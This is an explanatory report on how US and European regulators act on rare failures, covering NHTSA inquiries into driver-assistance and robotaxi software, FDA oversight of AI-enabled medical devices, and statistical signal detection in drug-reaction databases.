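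Two other points in the bulletin matter more for rare failures. Under *Wheels*, NHTSA can prove a defect without knowing its cause. Under the bulletin, software also has a defect when engineers know the cause of a hazard, even if nothing has yet failed on the road. The bulletin cites *Carburetors* in support of the second point, but nobody disputed the defect in that case, so a company could reasonably contest the agency's reading.

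The bulletin also says that a system may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers give up control but doesn't account for the foreseeable chance that they will be distracted when they need to take it back. A company therefore can't count on avoiding a recall by telling drivers to pay attention.

Finding the cause of a failure is more realistic for software than for metal parts. ARC and NHTSA argued for years about whether seven ruptures had a common cause, but every car on the same software version runs the same code. If one robotaxi misreads an arrangement of traffic cones, the others on that version will probably misread it too, allowing for differences in sensors, maps and weather. One well-documented event can therefore be strong evidence of a fault across a whole fleet, although it shows little about how often the fleet will meet those conditions.

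Engineers can also replay the event by feeding the recorded sensor data back into the software. They see whether it makes the same mistake, then try the corrected version on the same data. An inflator that has burst can't be retested this way. But if the corrected software brakes a second earlier, the recording no longer shows how other road users would have responded, so engineers have to simulate what happens next. The company usually holds the recordings and runs the tests, so a regulator has to trust it or demand the data.

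Software updates make recalls cheap because they can reach a fleet in days without anyone visiting a dealer, whereas replacing 51 million inflators would take millions of garage visits. The lower cost weakens the argument from *Wheels* that NHTSA should balance safety against cost. It also leaves less reason to wait for more crashes once someone has found the fault, provided that the update works and doesn't introduce a new one.

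### What NHTSA knew when it opened each inquiry

The vehicle counts below come from NHTSA, except the one for comma.ai, which comes from TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe*. No row includes the number of miles driven with the system on.

| Inquiry | Opened | Evidence at the time | Vehicles | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot, crashes at emergency scenes | August 2021 | 11 crashes, one death | About 765,000 | Recall of over two million cars after 28 months; inquiry closed in April 2024 and a new one opened into the fix |
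| Tesla FSD, poor visibility | October 2024 | Four crashes, one death | 2.4 million | Upgraded to an engineering analysis after 17 months |
| Tesla FSD, traffic violations | October 2025 | 58 incidents, including 14 crashes; 23 injuries | 2.9 million | Began as a preliminary evaluation; no recall ordered |
| Waymo, stopped school buses | October 2025 | Video of one incident | 2,895 in the later inquiry | Recall in under two months; inquiry into the fix opened in November 2026 |
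| comma.ai's openpilot, slow or stopped vehicles | September 2026 | Five crashes, three deaths | Over 30,000 | Preliminary evaluation, two months old in late November 2026 |

NHTSA opened these inquiries on very different amounts of evidence. It opened the Waymo inquiry after one video, because the video showed a dangerous manoeuvre near children that any car in the fleet might repeat. In 2026, it opened an inquiry into another robotaxi company, Avride, after 16 reported crashes and one injury. In April 2026, it closed an inquiry into Tesla's Smart Summon, which lets owners move a parked car by phone. The crashes had been too few and too minor to justify continuing, according to Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026).

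The main question in the Autopilot inquiry was whether to blame the drivers. NHTSA analysed 956 crashes, Quartz reports. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the driver had at least five seconds to react before impact, and in 19 of those the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot was not designed to keep drivers attentive, which is the kind of defect it had described in 2016, although Tesla could blame these drivers for not paying attention. NHTSA also compared Tesla with other carmakers and called it an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers' attention with a system that could operate almost anywhere. Comparing designs was sounder than comparing crash counts would have been, since Tesla's cars transmit more data than most.

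Tesla disagreed with the analysis but recalled the cars in December 2023, with an update that added controls and warnings. By May 2024, NHTSA had identified at least 20 crashes since the recall in which Autopilot was on. These crashes don't prove that the update failed, because drivers can ignore better warnings too, and nobody published an estimate of how many crashes the old version would have had over the same miles.

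The main evidence in the FSD visibility case concerns how the system fails. FSD relies on cameras and is supposed to detect when glare, dust or fog degrades their view and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect the problem or gave no warning until just before impact. In each of the further crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA also thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

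Tesla began work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash. It later found that the update, if installed, might have affected three of the nine incidents that NHTSA had identified by March 2026. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. By then the inquiry covered 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA (2026)), and the preliminary stage had taken 17 months. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* sets a target of eight months for that stage.

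Waymo moved faster, though not necessarily with better results. It told NHTSA that it had finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, about a month after the school bus inquiry opened. It filed the recall on 10 December, after the repair had been made. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update.

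Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the update, but that period lasted almost a year, and people who had heard about the problem may have reported more incidents. Still, the update was meant to keep the cars stopped, so a large number of later incidents would suggest that it had missed something. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the total count is not public, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March. But citations depend on somebody seeing the violation. Violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would be a better measure, and Waymo could probably calculate it from its logs.

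Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo issued a second recall in November 2026, covering 4,488 robotaxis, after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. Waymo did not yet have a permanent fix and is keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. Restricting one use of the software let the company act on 11 events without taking the whole fleet out of service.

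The comma.ai inquiry shows that the advantages of software have limits. The company sells a device that owners fit to ordinary cars, and anyone can modify its openpilot software. Castillo (2026), in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*, reports that the system was powered on or engaged in several of the five crashes, so NHTSA may not yet know whether it was driving in all of them. One fatal crash appears to be a Louisiana collision in which a Toyota hit an empty police car that had its lights flashing, killing two passengers. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot that outsiders had modified. The crash is evidence about both versions if the fault is in code they share, but comma.ai may have nothing to fix if the fault is in the modifications.

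According to the same report, comma.ai's website warns that stationary vehicles can affect openpilot's performance and that the software limits how hard it brakes. The company therefore knew of a possible cause, but under the 2016 guidance a warning doesn't settle whether the design accounts for inattentive drivers. Five crashes in 30,000 vehicles is one in 6,000, about 60 times the rate for FSD's nine visibility incidents in 3.2 million. The two rates cover different failures and the mileages are unknown, so the comparison couldn't support a finding, but a gap that large is a good reason to ask comma.ai for its data.

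### Why a safer driver can still have a defect

Robotaxi companies often point out that their cars crash less than human drivers do. Suppose that over ten million miles, human drivers cause 40 injuries and a robotaxi fleet causes ten, one of them because of a fault that sends cars into closed lanes. The fleet is four times as safe, but an update could remove the fault and make it safer still.

The comparison with human drivers bears on whether people should ride in robotaxis at all, but a defect inquiry concerns whether a particular failure poses an unreasonable risk. General Motors could not have excused carburettors that caught fire by showing that its customers crashed less often than Ford's. NHTSA can also act on a defect before anyone is hurt, when the overall crash rate may not reveal the danger. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions from its school bus problem, according to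 The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*, so the problem had added nothing to the company's crash rate.

Waymo's defenders could fairly ask why its cars should face a stricter standard than human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. One answer is that a single correction can stop a whole fleet from repeating the mistake, while the police can only deal with human drivers one at a time.

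The overall rate does matter when a regulator chooses a remedy. Grounding the fleet in the example would prevent the one injury from the fault, but if people drove the same ten million miles themselves, there would be 30 more injuries overall. This is a strong argument for an update or a ban on freeway driving instead of a general suspension, but it doesn't show that the fault is acceptable.

### Cruise: one crash and an incomplete account

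California suspended a whole driverless fleet after one crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. The DMV issues these permits and can suspend them immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public, so it didn't need to complete a defect case like NHTSA's.

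The DMV had two kinds of evidence, which justified different actions. One was the crash itself, which revealed a software fault. Cruise found that the car had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, and so pulled over when it should have stayed still. Any Cruise car running that software version could have done the same. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the fault, and estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ruling out even the higher of those rates from mileage alone would take 30 million miles without such a crash. Finding the fault from ordinary crash statistics, rather than from the record of this one crash, would have taken years.

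But this evidence mainly supported a software recall, perhaps with a pause until the update was ready. The other evidence was about Cruise's honesty. The DMV said that on the day after the crash, Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise staff had tried to play regulators the whole video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report.

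An incomplete account of a crash makes the company's other evidence less reliable, including its logs, its replays and its assurance that an update has solved the problem, though it doesn't make a car more likely to drag a pedestrian. The DMV cited both safety and misrepresentation when it suspended Cruise's permits, so nobody can know whether it would have grounded the fleet if Cruise had described the dragging on the first day. The misrepresentation better justifies a suspension that lasted beyond the software fix, because the DMV had to rely on Cruise to know whether the fix worked.

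## What makes the FDA act on a medical device, including one that uses AI?

The FDA depends on manufacturers for evidence even more than California depended on Cruise. When a medical device may have hurt someone, its manufacturer must investigate the event and evaluate the cause, so much of the FDA's evidence is the company's own account. The agency needs little evidence to require a report, and it can order a study with no sign that the device is failing. But to compel a recall, it must find a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.

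### From a first report to a compulsory recall

Under the eCFR regulation *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a manufacturer must report an event within 30 days of receiving information "from any source" that "reasonably suggests" its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies if the information reasonably suggests that the device malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm "if the malfunction were to recur". The likelihood of a recurrence doesn't matter, so a company must report a dangerous near miss even if it thinks the fault was a fluke.

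The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, but only manufacturers and importers must report malfunctions. A hospital that catches an error before it hurts a patient may therefore not report it to anyone.

Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a device in use. One ground for such an order is that the device's failure "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences", so the agency need not show that any failure has happened. The FDA can order these studies for devices in the upper two of its three risk classes, and most AI-enabled devices are in the middle class. Congress generally limited the studies to 36 months unless the manufacturer agrees to more, which could be too short for software that becomes less accurate in its fifth year.

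Section 518(e) of the same Act lets the FDA force a recall only if it first finds a "reasonable probability" that the device "would cause serious, adverse health consequences or death". The FDA must then order the company to stop distributing the device and to tell health professionals to stop using it. It can turn this order into a recall only after giving the company the opportunity for an informal hearing within ten days. The recall can't include devices that individual patients have, and the FDA must leave a device in hospitals if removing it would endanger patients more than keeping it.

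Unlike NHTSA, the FDA doesn't have to prove a defect before it orders a recall under this section. But the Act doesn't define "reasonable probability", which matters for rare failures. If a device kills one patient in a million, the risk to each patient is tiny, but the device will almost certainly kill someone if doctors use it on ten million patients.

The FDA rarely has to use this power, because companies nearly always start recalls themselves. The company has the design files, the customer list and often the only means of repair. If it refuses to start a recall, it risks an FDA order and lawsuits from anyone hurt in the meantime. It must also tell the FDA when it corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health.

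The FDA then puts the recall in one of three classes. Class I means a "reasonable probability" of serious harm or death, almost the same test as for a compulsory recall. In class II, the device may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the chance of serious harm is remote. In class III, harm is unlikely. The class doesn't determine the remedy. *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a guide from the professional society RAPS, notes that a recall doesn't necessarily mean users must stop using the device.

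The FDA can also speak publicly before it has classified a recall or confirmed a problem. Its 2016 guidance on emerging signals covers unconfirmed information that could change how doctors treat patients. When deciding whether to publish such information, staff consider how serious the harm is, how strong the evidence is, how many patients use the device and whether they have alternatives. The FDA also issues early alerts, which began as a pilot in 2024 and were extended to all devices in 2025. These announce corrections and removals that the agency thinks are probably high-risk but has not yet classified. Neither policy requires anything of the manufacturer. An early alert usually follows a company's decision to act, so it can shorten only the delay after that decision.

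### Why report counts don't give a failure rate

Reports go into MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports. According to *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), each report lists the device, the manufacturer, dates and an event type (malfunction, injury or death), and includes a written account. MAUDE doesn't record how many devices are in use or how often they are used.

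The number of reports also differs from the number of events. A hospital, a patient and a manufacturer may all report the same injury, while some manufacturers may send one summary covering many similar malfunctions. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 552 of 903 AI-enabled devices were eligible for such summaries.

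Researchers who want to compare products without knowing how often each is used need a substitute for that number. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) collected 8,617 MAUDE reports on catheters that pull blood clots out of vessels. It used keyword rules to sort 6,491 of them into five kinds of problem, including 2,806 broken or detached devices and 1,706 haemorrhages. The study had no count of procedures, so it divided each manufacturer's report count by the number of years over which that manufacturer had reports. It therefore ranks manufacturers and problems but gives no complication rates. Even the manufacturer rankings are doubtful, because companies differ in how many catheters they sell and how conscientiously they report.

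### How many reports exist for AI-enabled devices

Several groups have tried to match MAUDE reports or recalls to the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, which the agency says is incomplete. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked cleared devices to their reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used the FDA's authorisation numbers to find reports and recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) looked only at recalls. Ren and colleagues searched by company and device name and added safety notices from 18 European countries. Journalists made a further count for Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February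 2026).

| Source | AI-enabled devices | Reports | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | 943, from 2010 to 2023 | Not counted |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 489, on 36 devices | 113, of 40 devices |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | Not counted | 182, of 60 devices |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 52 devices with at least one MAUDE report | 43 devices |
| Reuters | 1,357 | At least 1,401, from 2021 to October 2025 | Not counted |

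The totals differ partly because the studies used different device lists and dates. The method of matching probably matters too, because Lin and colleagues found about half as many reports as Babic and colleagues even though they searched up to November 2024. All the totals are tiny compared with the two million device reports the FDA receives each year.

A few products account for most of the reports. In the data from Babic and colleagues, 319 of the 943 reports concerned a system that identifies microbes and 275 concerned a blood glucose monitor, together 63%. The top four product codes, which are FDA categories for similar devices, accounted for 82%. (The paper also attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but its own table doesn't support that figure.) These counts are weak evidence of which products are dangerous. A remote heart-monitoring platform had only two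 reports, but both concerned a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

The event type can also mislead. Both deaths in the data involved users of the glucose monitor, but both written accounts indicated that the device was not responsible. An analyst who counted deaths without reading the accounts would have attributed two to the device without evidence. The reports are also often incomplete. All 943 lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, compared with 22% for devices in general.

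### How often a wrong output appears in the records

Nobody knows what share of wrong outputs leads to a report, because nobody has counted the wrong outputs. In the data from Babic and colleagues, 91% of reports were malfunctions, and most of those about the microbe system described misidentified organisms. So a wrong output can enter MAUDE as a malfunction, at least when a laboratory can check the answer. But even after adding the European notices, Ren and colleagues found a recorded output problem for 26 of 903 devices and a software problem for 38. Of the 1,401 reports that Reuters found, at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

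Manufacturers also disagree with the people who report failures about what counts as a wrong output. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to data display problems and told the FDA that some involved "user confusion". Engineers need to know whether the algorithm or the display was at fault so they can fix it, though the difference may not matter to a doctor who doesn't see the abnormal rhythm.

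Recalls reveal more errors of this kind. Lee and colleagues attributed 109 of 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, and Lin and colleagues attributed 85 of 113 to software. Both groups counted some devices many times, including one recalled 27 times for faults such as underestimating a dose. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported that the US health department said it was "not able to confirm" the figures from Lee and colleagues. The true number of corrections may well be higher, since Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies did not label as recalls.

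Many recalls evidently begin with evidence that never appears in MAUDE. Of the 40 recalled devices that Lin and colleagues identified, 26 had no matching report. Ren and colleagues found neither a report nor a European notice for 22 of 43. Imperfect matching may explain some of these gaps, but companies also find faults through their own tests and through complaints they aren't required to report.

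In the data from Lin and colleagues, 39% of devices with reports were recalled, against 4% of those without. Some of these reports may have come after the decision to recall the device, because a recall can prompt users to report problems, and a European safety notice is itself a company's announcement that it is correcting a device. The difference therefore doesn't show that reports predict recalls this well.

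A regulator might learn more from what happened before the device went on sale. Lee and colleagues found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. To get 510(k) clearance, a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to an older one, usually without a new trial in patients. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Devices from publicly traded manufacturers had 5.9 times the odds, but that could be because their devices are used more widely. These associations could help the FDA decide where to look first, but they don't show that any particular device is faulty.

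### TruDi: more reports after an update

Reuters investigated the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. Until then, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. By November 2025, it had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people had reportedly been injured. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. Both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

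Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence of a causal link between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it only distributed the system. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims.

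Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but there is no public figure for the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after the update, the rate of reports per operation would hardly have changed. Publicity about the lawsuits may also have prompted reports, and surgeons can injure a carotid artery without any navigation software.

It is also unclear which part of TruDi would be at fault. Most of the injury reports allege that it misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were, but the AI feature that Acclarent advertised identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. A tracking fault unrelated to AI could also produce a wrong position. An investigator would want recordings of each operation to check whether the AI feature was running and to replay the data through the previous software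 version, as engineers do with robotaxis.

Integra is right that a report proves little, and these reports could not support a compulsory recall on their own. But they would justify the FDA asking the company for operation counts and recordings. The FDA could probably also order a section 522 study, since an error about where an instrument is inside someone's head could have serious consequences. Outsiders can't tell whether the agency has opened an inquiry, because the health department doesn't discuss possible or ongoing compliance matters.

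### Why nobody reports a slow decline

TruDi's alleged errors happened in an operating theatre, where a surgeon could see that something had gone wrong. An AI tool that reads scans can become less accurate without any such event, either because the patients change or because the link between their characteristics and the disease changes. Babic and colleagues point out that MAUDE has no way to record either kind of drift, since neither is an adverse event.

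Suppose a tool finds 90% of cancers when it goes on sale, but only 85% three years later because hospitals have bought new scanners. A hospital that scans 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer, should expect 10 misses at first and 15 after the decline. Even if the tool hadn't changed, chance would produce 15 or more misses about 7% of the time, so the hospital might not notice the decline even if it learned of every miss. Across 100 such hospitals, misses would rise from about 1,000 to about 1,500, while chance would typically move the total by about 30. Anyone with all the results could see the decline, but each report describes only one patient.

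It's also hard to call any single miss a malfunction. A malfunction is a failure to perform as intended, and a tool that is specified to find 90% of cancers will miss ten in every hundred when it works as intended. Malfunctions are even harder to identify when a device outputs a probability. If it gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have been right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but as Babic and colleagues explain, that error is visible only across the group.

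When software misses a disease, often nobody learns of it in time to connect the two. A patient whose scan looks clear goes home, and by the time another doctor finds the cancer, the first result may seem like bad luck or a radiologist's mistake. One false negative from HeartFlow, a heart analysis service, did reach MAUDE because the patient later had serious chest pain and a new scan contradicted the result. HeartFlow traced the error to an analyst, not its software. Doctors who merely find a tool unhelpful may ignore it instead of reporting it.

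The reporting rule does little to correct this. A manufacturer must investigate once it becomes aware of a reportable event, but it may never become aware of a decline in accuracy if it doesn't compare its device's answers with later diagnoses.

### What the FDA has proposed

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their lives, and MedTech Dive reports that it covers monitoring after deployment. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026 and did not finish it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalizing the guidance is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with draft guidance on generative AI.

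In September 2025, the FDA also requested comments on how to measure devices' performance in use, including metrics, data sources and "triggers for reassessment", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. A trigger might be a five-percentage-point fall in the share of cancers found, but the agency was still asking what the triggers should be.

In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper seeking views on devices that use generative AI, such as software that drafts a diagnosis in words. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and asks 26 questions, some of them about monitoring. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it drew more than 500 comments. According to the law firm Katten, companies may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. If a device runs on another company's language model, an update by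 the supplier could change the device's answers even though the manufacturer's own code stays the same.

As of late 2026, the FDA has proposals but no general rule requiring manufacturers to measure the accuracy of AI-enabled devices in use. It can require monitoring of particular devices, under section 522 or as a condition of authorisation. Final guidance would set out what the agency expects but, unlike a regulation, wouldn't bind companies.

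Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months if they have significantly updated the training data or if the conditions of use have changed substantially. The FDA could use these reports to see where accuracy might have fallen, but somebody would still have to check the device's answers against later diagnoses. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances expire unless the company supplies confirming evidence. The company would then have to show that its device works, instead of the FDA having to show that it doesn't. But a useful device could lose its clearance because a small company couldn't afford the study.

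Either approach would need FDA staff who can judge the results, and the agency has lost many of them. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main unit for evaluating these devices left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A second unit, which wrote policy on AI devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. The health department says the FDA is still recruiting.

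## How do drug regulators find a signal in millions of reports?

Drug regulators rarely know how many people take each drug, so they look for disproportionality, which means that a harm makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. If liver failure appears in 1% of all reports but in 5% of the reports about one drug, somebody should read those reports, however many people take the drug.

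Computers make the comparison because there is too much data for staff to do it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance, the European Union's database of suspected drug reactions. It held about ten million reports by 2016, according to the EMA presentation *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (Candore, 2016). CIOMS describes a database with about 15,000 drug names and 16,000 terms for medical events, which gives 240 million possible drug-event pairs. EMA calls a score above the cut-off a "signal of disproportionate reporting". It isn't yet a signal in the usual sense, because nobody has judged whether the link is worth checking, so "alert" is a less confusing name.

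### Four scores from one table

All the common scores start from the same four counts:

| | Reports that mention the event | Reports that don't |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | A | B |
| All other drugs | C | D |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of other drugs' reports:

PRR = [A ÷ (A + B)] ÷ [C ÷ (C + D)]

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

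ROR = (A × D) ÷ (B × C)

For a rare event the two are almost equal, because nearly all reports are in B and D.

The other two scores compare A with E, the number of reports expected if the drug and the event were unrelated. With N reports in total, E = (A + B) × (A + C) ÷ N. The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of A ÷ E, so 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many and 2 means four times as many. The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) estimates A ÷ E itself. Analysts adjust both scores when the counts are small.

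A study of hair-loss drugs, *Androgenetic alopecia drugs and male infertility*, uses a typical set of cut-offs, along with a minimum of three reports:

| Score | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with chi-squared of at least 4 |
| ROR | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1 |
| IC | IC minus two standard deviations above 0 |
| EBGM | Lower 5% bound, called EB05, above 2 |

With the minimum of three reports, the PRR cut-off is known as the Evans rule, after a 2001 paper by Evans, Waller and Davis.

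### How one report changes the outcome

Suppose a database holds a million reports, of which 1,000 concern a certain drug. Of the 999,000 reports about other drugs, 999, or one in 1,000, mention a particular event. If the drug has nothing to do with the event, about one of its 1,000 reports should mention it.

The chi-squared in the Evans rule measures how far the four counts are from what one would expect if the drug and the event were unrelated:

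χ² = N × (AD − BC)² ÷ [(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)]

For a rare event this is close to (A − E)² ÷ E. If one report is expected, three reports give about 2² = 4 and four give about 3² = 9. The exact values are slightly lower, and Yates's correction, which some analysts apply to small counts, lowers them further.

| Reports of the event | PRR | Chi-squared | With Yates's correction | Evans rule | Lower bound of ROR | Lower bound of IC |
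|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.99 | 2.24 | Fails | 0.97 | −0.83 |
| 4 | 4 | 8.97 | 6.23 | Passes | 1.50 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 5 | 15.94 | 12.20 | Passes | 2.08 | 0.34 |

With three reports, the drug misses the chi-squared cut-off by 0.01. A fourth report would put it well above the cut-off, but if a reviewer then found that two of the four described the same patient, the count would fall back to three and the alert would disappear. Reports about other drugs can also change the outcome. If 990 of them mentioned the event instead of 999, chi-squared would be 4.06 and three reports would be enough.

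Four reports is not strong evidence either. When one report is expected, chance alone produces four or more about 2% of the time. That would be persuasive if somebody had already suspected this drug of causing this event, but the computer checks every pair of drug and event. Among 1,000 unrelated pairs with one expected report each, about 19 would have four or more reports.

The result also depends on which rule the regulator uses. Four reports pass the ROR cut-off but fail the IC cut-off. EMA uses the ROR. According to Candore, it also requires at least three reports for medicines on its additional monitoring list, which are mostly new, and at least five for others. Four reports could therefore raise an alert about a medicine on the list but not about one that isn't.

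The PRR depends on what else people report, so a PRR of 4 doesn't mean the drug makes the event four times as likely. Suppose news stories about a rash bring in another 1,000 reports about the drug, none of which mentions the event. The PRR falls to 2 and chi-squared to 1.99, so the drug fails the Evans rule although it is just as dangerous as before. If lawsuits over a different drug instead add 2,000 reports of the same event, the event looks common among other drugs and the PRR falls to 1.3. CIOMS calls this masking. EMA leaves litigation reports out of the calculation, though its staff still use them when they evaluate a signal.

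### Why some scores shrink small numbers

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is about 100 whether regulators receive one report where 0.01 were expected or 100 reports where one was expected. But a single mistaken report could account for the first result.

Bayesian scores, such as the usual versions of the IC and the EBGM, start from an assumption that the true ratio is probably close to 1, because most drugs have nothing to do with most events. Reports then move the estimate from 1 towards the observed ratio. While there are few reports, the assumption dominates and the estimate stays close to 1, which statisticians call shrinkage. As reports accumulate, they outweigh the assumption. One common version of the IC has the effect of adding half a report to both the observed and the expected count:

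IC = log₂[(A + ½) ÷ (E + ½)]

For one report where 0.01 were expected, the shrunk ratio is 1.5 ÷ 0.51, or about 2.9 instead of 100. For 100 reports where one was expected, it is 100.5 ÷ 1.5, or 67. The four reports in the worked example shrink from a ratio of 4 to 3, and the lower bound ends up just below the cut-off. (The table above uses this version.)

The empirical Bayes method estimates its starting assumption from the database. If the ratios for most pairs are close to 1, an unusual ratio based on a few reports is probably a fluke, so the method shrinks it strongly. If the ratios vary widely, the method shrinks it less. Calculating an EBGM therefore requires data on many pairs, not just a single two-by-two table.

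CIOMS illustrates shrinkage with reports of back pain among people taking the painkiller suprofen. As people reported other problems with suprofen from mid-1983, the IC for back pain fell below zero. The first report of back pain raised it above zero in the last quarter of 1983, when the database had only 46 reports about the drug. But the interval around the IC was so wide that the score meant little, and its lower bound did not rise above zero until the third report, in the last quarter of 1985.

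An analyst relying on the cut-off would have waited two years after the first report. That may have been too long, depending on what the first report described, since a single well-documented case can sometimes justify action. Shrinkage removes many false alerts, but its main drawback is that it also delays some real ones, and the delay is worst for rare harms. CIOMS found that Bayesian and other scores give much the same results once a drug-event pair has about five reports.

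### How many alerts are right

Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, tested 15 rules based on five scores on seven databases, four of which belonged to companies. They listed the known side effects of 220 products, then calculated which pairs of product and reaction would have raised an alert in each month of past data. They measured sensitivity, the share of known side effects that raised an alert, and precision, the share of alerts that concerned a known side effect.

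No rule was best in every database, and changing the cut-off affected the results much more than changing the score. In a chart of averages from Candore's presentation, no rule found more than about half of the known reactions, and no more than about 30% of any rule's alerts were right. With a suitable cut-off, the ROR could produce results like those of any other score. A regulator may as well choose the score that is easiest to calculate and explain, then concentrate on choosing the cut-off.

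The presentation also gives figures for EudraVigilance alone:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound of ROR above 1, at least 3 reports | 40.6% | 11.0% |
| Lower bound of ROR above 1, at least 5 reports | 35.6% | 15.3% |
| Event on EMA's list of designated medical events | 19.1% | 15.4% |
| Fatal case of an important medical event | 40.9% | 5.4% |

Suppose there are 1,000 known reactions to find. With a minimum of three reports, the ROR rule finds 406 of them and raises about 3,690 alerts. With a minimum of five, it finds 356 and raises about 2,330. The stricter rule therefore misses 50 more reactions but spares staff about 1,300 false alerts, or 26 for each additional reaction missed. It may be worth using if most of the missed reactions are mild, but not if they include liver failure.

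EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends raising the minimum number of reports rather than the minimum ratio. Disproportionality scores correlate with the increase in risk found in epidemiological studies, so a higher minimum ratio would exclude reactions that a drug makes only modestly more common. A drug that makes heart attacks 1.5 times as common may hurt more people than one that makes a very rare disease ten times as common.

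EMA can also catch serious harms before many reports accumulate. It keeps a list of designated medical events, which are serious conditions that medicines are known to cause, and staff review reports of them whatever the ratio. Among drug-event pairs that had not reached the ROR cut-off with three reports, 14.4% of the flags from this list were correct, a slightly higher share than for the ROR rule itself. So for a short list of serious events, knowing the kind of harm can be as useful as a statistical test. NHTSA's risk matrix relies on a similar judgement about severe failures.

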